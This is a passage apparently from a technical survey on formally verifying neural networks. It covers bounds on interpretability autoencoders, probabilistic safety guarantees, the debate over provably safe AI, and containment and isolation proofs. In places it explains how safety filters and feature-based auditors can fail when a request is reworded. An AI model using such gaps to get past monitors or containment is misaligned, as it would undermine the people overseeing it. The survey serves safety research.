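A second group in Munich used its VNN-COMP entry, CORA, on parts of larger models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the small networks that researchers train to make a language model's internals readable. A sparse autoencoder takes the vector that a model has computed for a token at some layer and reconstructs it from a few active "features", each with a human-readable label. A transcoder uses such features to imitate a layer's feedforward part, the block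 of ordinary neurons that follows attention. If either network is inaccurate, the labels describe something that the model doesn't do.

For a transcoder, the property is that it stays close to the original everywhere in a set $H$ of vectors:

$$|\mathrm{MLP}(h)_j - \mathrm{TC}(h)_j| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in H \text{ and every coordinate } j.$$

Here MLP is the feedforward part and TC is the transcoder. CORA runs the two side by side, subtracts their outputs and bounds the difference. A search then looks for the smallest $\delta$ that CORA can prove. For an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input, $h$ replaces $\mathrm{MLP}(h)$.

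The study covers GPT-2, two Gemma models from Google, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1.2 billion parameters, and a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason. Among the reported bounds, only those for GPT-2's transcoders cover part of the language model itself, the feedforward block of one layer. For the other four models, CORA bounded how well the sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input, a calculation that includes no layer of the model.

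Ladner and Althoff built each set $H$ by replacing words with synonyms, running each version through the model, recording the vector at the chosen layer and taking the smallest box around the recorded vectors. The box contains many points that don't correspond to any sentence, and it may leave out rewordings they did not try. They verified 200 sentences per model, and the median time was 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop with a graphics card.

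Llama's autoencoder keeps the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features and sets the rest to zero. A feature is undecided if it is among the 32 for some points in the box and possibly not for others. These are the results at layer 1, with medians over the sentences:

| Rewording | Undecided features | Largest error found by an attack | Proved limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
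| All content words before the target | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Whole sentence, by a language model | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

In the last row nearly every feature is undecided, yet the bound is only ten times the error that the attack found. The bound works because the method uses the fact that exactly 32 features are active, whichever they are. In all the models, both the attacks and the proofs gave worse results for deeper layers, so the imitation itself gets poorer there.

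A test on GPT-2's layer 6, which applied the same $\epsilon$ to every coordinate, shows most clearly how fast the bounds deteriorate. The median proved error for the published autoencoder was 11 at $\epsilon = 0.01$, 68 at 0.05 and 320 at 0.1. At 0.5 it was 51,200, which is too large to be informative. The boxes around real rewordings had a median radius of 0.69 at that layer, but the method still gets results on them because they are narrower in most coordinates.

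Ladner and Althoff reduced the proved error on these boxes by about 90% by retraining the autoencoder to tighten its bounds, much as certified training does for classifiers. But of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the top 20 throughout the box. They attribute this partly to the model, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the rewordings that replaced a single word.

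Their opening example has the same weakness as all embedding sets. In a request about culturing a laboratory sample, "someone" becomes "somebody", and the features related to biology drop out of the eight strongest. An attack found this result by searching the whole box. The point it found lies among the vectors of reworded sentences but may not be the vector of any of them, so the example does not show that changing one word hides the features.

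### One layer near one prompt, or the whole model

A proof about one layer holds only for inputs in a given set. It becomes a proof about the model only if the earlier layers never produce outputs outside that set. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, and propose linking the layers one at a time. If the verifier shows that the first layer's outputs stay within a radius of 0.3 for every input in its box, the proof for the second layer must cover a box of at least that radius, and so on through the last layer.

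Such a chain fails at the first layer whose proved outputs don't fit into the next box. Enlarging that box fixes the problem there but also enlarges the outputs after it. In the current results the boxes are too small, by a factor of five at GPT-2's layer 6. Retraining the model so that its layers spread their inputs less would help, though the model would lose some ability. Ladner and Althoff leave this to future work.

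A completed chain would prove a property of a whole language model, but only for one prompt and its rewordings. Covering every prompt would require a first box that contains all of them, and the bounds from such a box would be useless.

### No formula for harm

Robustness can be expressed as inequalities on a network's outputs. These inequalities can capture whether the most likely token changes, but not whether an answer is harmless, because harm depends on what the whole text means and who will use it.

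There are substitutes that do have a formula:

- One can require that the model's first token belongs to a refusal whenever the prompt is in a given set. The model may still go on to comply after it.
- One can forbid certain words. Dangerous instructions may consist entirely of ordinary ones.
- One can let a second network judge the answer and prove that it always approves. The verifier then has to handle both networks, and the proof is only as good as the judge.

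Some researchers try to bound the probability of failure instead of covering every input. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims at guarantees about rare events, such as a harmful answer that a model gives once in a great many attempts. According to the paper, earlier work on certifying transformers dealt with adversarial robustness and not with such events. Engineers estimate the probability of rare failures in control systems with sampling methods that seek out unlikely cases, but adapting these methods to language models remains an open problem.

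The limits of sampling show why verification would be useful. If none of a million sampled answers is harmful, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about three in a million. A service that gives a billion answers could still produce 3,000 harmful ones. The estimate also holds only for prompts like those in the sample, and people who want a harmful answer will write different ones. Sampling doesn't avoid the problem of lacking a formula for harm either, because someone has to decide which answers count as harmful.

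Agarwal and colleagues instead replace the model with something simpler, a weighted automaton. It has a fixed number of states, and each token moves weight between them according to a table. Known algorithms can check a property of such an automaton over infinitely many texts. They propose a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some automaton's. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all texts, so the probabilities that the model and the automaton assign to any set of texts differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the automaton never produces a forbidden text and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the model produces one at most 0.5% of the time, which would be a poor guarantee for a widely used model.

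Building the automaton is harder still. Agarwal and colleagues start from a single-layer transformer and fill a matrix with its outputs on every combination of two short texts. With GPT-2's vocabulary and texts of up to two tokens, the matrix would have about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries. The approach defines precisely what it means to verify a model on all texts at once, but nothing yet suggests it would work on a model of practical size.

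### The distance in parameters

Developers usually keep the sizes of the most capable models secret, but open-weight models indicate the scale. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. The table shows how many times larger it is than some networks on which verifiers have produced results.

| Network | Parameters | Mistral Large 4 is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP classifier | 4,000 | 260 million times |
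| Larger of the contest's vision transformers | 76,000 | 14 million times |
| GPT-2, next token, with sampled error estimates | 124 million | 8,500 times |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 7,600 times |
| Autoencoder for Llama 3.2 | 537 million | 2,000 times |

The last figure comes from the autoencoder's 131,072 features, each with 2,048 input weights and 2,048 output weights. The autoencoder is almost four times the size of VGGNet16, but a laptop was enough to verify it because it has a single hidden layer.

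The ratio of 7,600 to VGGNet16 understates the distance, because VGGNet16 has no attention and some of its properties vary only a single pixel. The ratio of 14 million is based on the right kind of network, but it counts the vision transformers as solved, which is true only if ACT's unconfirmed answers are right. Even then, a verifier 14 million times faster could not verify a model 14 million times larger if each further layer loosened the bounds and multiplied the number of cases.

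The size of the verification problem depends on the length of the prompt as well as the model. Eight tokens gave GPT-2 6,144 free values, and 1,000 tokens would give it 768,000 with the same number of parameters. Many very large models also send each token through only a few of their blocks of neurons. This reduces computation when the model runs, but a verifier has to consider every block that some input in the set might select, as with the undecided features in Llama's autoencoder.

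A smaller $\epsilon$ also makes it possible to verify larger models. At $\epsilon = 0$ the box is a single point, so one run of the model is enough to check the property, whatever the model's size.

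## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over proofs of safety for advanced AI

Nobody has proved that a frontier model is safe, and some of the best-known advocates of proof do not intend to try. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using large neural networks to discover algorithms, then running those algorithms as ordinary software that comes with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people deploy will "generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

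### Proving code instead of weights

The two-input network from the earlier sections is small enough to convert by hand. On every input it gives the same result as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3 - \max(0,\; 2x_1,\; x_1 + |x_2|).$$

With both inputs between −1 and 1, none of the three terms exceeds 2, so $f$ is at least 1. This proof needs no linear bounds and no case splits. But converting a sum of $n$ ReLUs in the same way can produce up to $2^n$ terms, so the proposal works only if large networks have learned algorithms with short descriptions, and nobody knows how much of a language model's ability can be described that way.

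Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are better than other software at learning, but not at running what they have learned. During training, a small change to a weight produces a small, measurable change in the error, which indicates how to adjust the weights next. A search through all possible programs has no such signal to follow. Once training ends, the network is only one way of carrying out a computation, so they expect verified software to match its performance. ACAS Xu is evidence against this. Its engineers already had explicit software, a lookup table, and planned to replace it with networks that take up less than a six-hundredth of the memory. A lookup table is a crude program, though, and a better-designed one might have been just as small.

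The proposal relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. The search for a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length, but is much shorter if an AI system can break the task into parts. If each step offers two choices, a 100-step proof has about $10^{30}$ candidates, while two separate 50-step halves have about $2 \times 10^{15}$ in total.

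In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave success rates for two versions of the task. When a person supplied the program and its specification and the AI system wrote only the proof, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% within a year. When the AI system had to write the program too, it succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, a language that automates part of the proof, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

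By late 2025, frontier models had crossed a threshold in formal proof, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). The essay describes a language model as a source of endless candidate proofs, some of them wrong, which a conventional checker accepts or rejects. The risk then shifts to the specification. For example, if a sorting program's specification requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the checker will accept the proof. The essay therefore recommends reviewing and testing specifications more carefully than before.

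Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, is the contest's best evidence for the first half of Tegmark's plan, because a coding agent wrote it. But it did not come with a proof of its own correctness. People trust it because other programs have failed to refute its answers and because of its results on a few problems with known solutions. Tegmark wants to replace this kind of evidence.

### Whether a missing proof means a flaw

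Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only their path guarantees control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful hostile system may find.

This argument concerns only whether a proof exists, not whether anyone could find or store it. The shortest proof might be little better than a list of all the cases. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN gave no answer on 77 vision transformer instances. In exact arithmetic, each of these has either a proof or a counterexample, and the designers' attack had found no counterexample. So a system can be safe without anyone being able to show it, and a developer who deploys only proven systems would have to reject some safe ones.

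*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that every sound verification system misses some instances, however much computing power it has. It argues that some instances contain more information than a given formal system can handle. The argument has a precedent in Gregory Chaitin's 1974 proof that a fixed set of axioms cannot show that any particular string needs a description longer than a certain limit. This barrier does not affect the contest's problems, which are hard because of the time and memory they require. A complete verifier can decide any property of a ReLU network on a box by checking finitely many cases.

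### World models and specifications

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a wider family of approaches. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, who helped to write Reluplex. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
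- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A guarantee of this kind does not require anyone to analyse the AI system's weights. Suppose a water tank must never hold more than 10 units. An AI system proposes how much water to add each minute, and a small program caps the proposal $u$ at the free space, $10 - h$, where $h$ is the current level. If the next level is $h$ plus whatever flows in, it never exceeds 10, however many parameters the AI system has. That assumption about the next level is the world model. If the level sensor can read 0.2 too low, the guarantee fails until someone learns of the error and lowers the cap by 0.2.

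Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read. Automated testing with adaptive inputs is at level 4. A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that the probability is zero, is at level 9. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. A correct "holds" result from a sound verifier in the contest would count as level 9, but most contest properties relate only a network's inputs to its outputs and don't involve a world model.

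The power grid benchmark comes closest to the full scheme. Its world model is the equations of the grid, and its specification is a set of limits on the grid's state. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 68 of the benchmark's 69 instances in 2026. The contest has a weaker record on certificates, which Dalrymple and colleagues want other parties to be able to audit. In 2023 Marabou received full points for 200 "holds" answers on the vision transformers, and the unsoundness in its results was discovered only because a rival team investigated afterwards.

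Dalrymple and colleagues write that specifications are routine for controllers but harder to write for more general systems. Requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice, for example, would take a definition of harm and a very detailed model of what people do with advice. The researchers suggest that AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree.

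Errors in the world model also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof over $n$ steps guarantees safety only with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, that is about 37% after 1,000 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but reply to critics that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

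### The sceptics' case

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, lists Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical things. His main example is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had exhaustively checked its landing software for design errors, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. He objects especially to the proposal that DNA synthesis machines should come with a proof that they cannot make anything dangerous. Such a proof would require predicting how a new virus affects a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and researchers had chosen that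 cell for its simplicity.

Dickson also describes advocates as seeking a guaranteed failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications may themselves contain probabilities of harm. This objection applies less to Tegmark and Omohundro, who do write about systems that provably cannot do certain things. Dickson's main point still holds, because a bound on a probability needs an accurate world model as much as a proof of impossibility does.

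Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests Python programs on generated inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* he makes three objections. First, even a language model with only a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and proofs that treat its rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. Second, a proof relative to a world model still requires someone to show that that world model matches reality. Third, verified software is worth having but cannot replace general AI systems, because it will not compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. He adds that anyone could turn a harmless tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answers.

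The contest's results partly support the first objection. Its largest network has 138 million parameters, well short of a few billion, and in 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. But four programs got all 100 SAT ReLU instances right, even though that benchmark leaves no margin for rounding. Rounding can invalidate a proof with a margin near zero, but it does not make every such proof irrelevant.

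The contest's results support Hatfield-Dodds more clearly on competitiveness. One answer to the problem of scale is that engineers need to verify only systems designed for verification. Certified training makes neural networks easier to verify, but the resulting classifiers are much less accurate than ordinary ones. Verified code might avoid this trade-off, since it doesn't have to suit a verifier's loose bounds, but nobody has yet demonstrated verified code that does what a large language model does.

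### Controllers, filters and containment

Both sides can agree on narrower uses of proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. It suggests formal verification for AI-written code, for the software around a model and for the measures that contain it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives as examples proofs that an agent can operate only within approved systems, that sensitive processes stay isolated, and that limits on copying data out of a system always hold. These properties concern ordinary software, so the lack of a definition of harm is no obstacle. A proof of isolation does not show that the model inside is harmless, and it does not rule out harm through a channel the isolated system is permitted to use.

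One sceptic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to expect useful sound bounds or non-trivial specifications, but supports monitoring AI systems while they run. Another doubts much of the programme but thinks AI systems could help with software security.

Researchers who build neural network verifiers usually base their case on controllers. Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem and justify the work by the need to certify autonomous vehicles, robots and other physical systems. A controller often has few inputs, and engineers already know what it must not do. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a specification can be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. For example, nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can define a collision. A car can also carry monitors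 that switch to a simpler backup when an assumption fails.

The contest results support this position well on ACAS Xu, where alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 186 instances in 2026. They give less reason for confidence on other controllers. Only two of the thirteen programs proved anything on the Lyapunov benchmark, which has a network of 275 parameters. On adaptive cruise control, the organisers credited both a proof and a counterexample for the same instance.

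Filters for language models are harder to prove safe than controllers. Verifiers can handle a small classifier that blocks harmful requests, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances on the safeNLP sentence classifiers. But these proofs cover sets of embeddings, and a reworded request may fall outside them. Access rules don't have this problem because they refer to files and network addresses.

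Researchers are also extending verifiers to other kinds of network. *NNV3* (2026) draws on work by the tool's developers on fairness, image segmentation and graph neural networks.

### Randomized smoothing

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) argues for bounding the probability of failure in robots and vehicles, partly because exact verification can take exponentially longer as models grow. Two existing methods give probabilistic guarantees by running a network repeatedly, and the compute needed for each run grows only in proportion to the network's size.

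Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with the majority vote of that classifier on many noisy copies of the input. Each copy adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value. Suppose the winning class receives a share $p$ of the votes. If an adversary moves the input by a Euclidean distance $r$, the noisy copies move too, but the old and new clouds of points overlap. Even for the worst possible classifier, the class keeps a share of at least

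$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $p = 0.84$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, no change smaller than about 0.5 can alter the vote.

The proof doesn't depend on the network's structure, so it applies equally to attention, sign functions and networks of any depth. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used it to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Within that radius, an adversary can change a few values by a large amount, or all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph by 0.0013 each, about a third of one brightness step.

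The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, and the original network may still fail on inputs very close to the image. The noise lowers accuracy, and since $p$ is an estimate, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If the network classifies all 100,000 noisy copies the same way, the largest radius that can be certified with 99.9% confidence is about $3.8\sigma$. For a language model, 100,000 runs per answer would take far too much computation, and adding noise to embeddings would again leave unclear which texts the radius covers.

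No verifier has proved a property of the traffic sign networks, because their sign functions are discontinuous. Smoothing could work on them, since the argument above does not require continuity. But its guarantee would cover a vote over noisy copies of the input, not the original network. For VGGNet16, alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the original network in 2026.

Developers can also get guarantees with little computation by training a network with a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a poor fit for language models because the limit applies to embeddings instead of texts, gives looser bounds with every layer, and prevents the sharply focused attention that transformers need for algorithmic tasks.

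### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which NNV already uses in the contest, relies on random sampling. If one draws 100 numbers independently from the same distribution, the last has at most a 1% chance of being smaller than all the others. So if a tester runs a network on 99 random inputs from a box and notes the lowest output, the next random input has at most a 1% chance of giving a lower one. This holds for any network, and with 999,999 runs the limit falls to one in a million.

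Sampling gives no guarantee against an adversary who chooses the input. The spike function in the first section is zero except in a tiny gap, which random samples will almost always miss. The resulting guarantee about random inputs is correct even though the output is not always zero. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. If a neuron adds up 3,072 input values with weights of equal size, an adversary who chooses every change can shift the sum 96 times as far as a random point in the same box typically does.

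This method may have contributed to NNV's "holds" answers on the CIFAR-100 classifiers in 2026, of which there were five more than PyRAT's. SoundnessBench is the strongest evidence against treating such answers as proofs, because random samples are even less likely than ordinary attacks to find its hidden counterexamples. A conformal guarantee may be enough for a component that faces only random variation, such as sensor noise. However, it requires future inputs to follow the same distribution as the sample, which may not hold when people deliberately choose inputs to misuse a system.

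### Proofs from an understanding of the model

The methods described so far treat a network as a black box or as a list of operations. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network solves its task. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no feedforward layers and, going by its dimensions, about 8,300 parameters.

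"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024) proves a different property from robustness: a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on every input is also a valid proof and gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length.

Their analysis showed that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, and the last number in the list, where the model gives its answer, has almost no effect on this. One proof uses the separation between attending and copying to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and extend the result to all others. Shorter proofs check fewer sequences. Some also use the fact that attention hardly depends on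 the last number, and treat whatever this explanation leaves out as noise.

| Proof | Operations, about | Accuracy proved, average |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Smaller set of sequences | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |

The direct path is the connection that skips the attention head. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. After that, the bound falls quickly. Gross and colleagues name "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle to short proofs. If an explanation leaves out 100 small terms of size 0.1 with random signs, they usually add up to about 1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 10. Later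 layers would magnify the difference.

Exploiting a network's structure has also reduced the computation needed for proofs in the competition. FastBATLLNN, a verifier specialized for two-level lattice networks, won the benchmark for those networks in 2022. But by 2023 alpha-beta-CROWN, a general verifier, also settled all 32 instances, so the specialization gave no lasting advantage. The unsolved vision transformers have two or three layers, while the models studied by Gross and colleagues have one. This suggests that accumulated errors could become a problem for their approach with only one or two more layers.

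Later work has studied real language models but made narrower claims. Ladner and Althoff bounded how accurately sparse autoencoders and transcoders imitate single layers, which a compact proof would need before it could rely on them. They imagine a safety auditor who reads a model's active features to decide whether to refuse a request. In GPT-2's worst layer, an attack within the range of one-word substitutions left an average overlap of 0.27 between the autoencoder's 20 strongest features before and after (1 would mean identical sets). Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself. Either way, a proof built on those features could not assume that they stay the same when someone replaces a word with a synonym.
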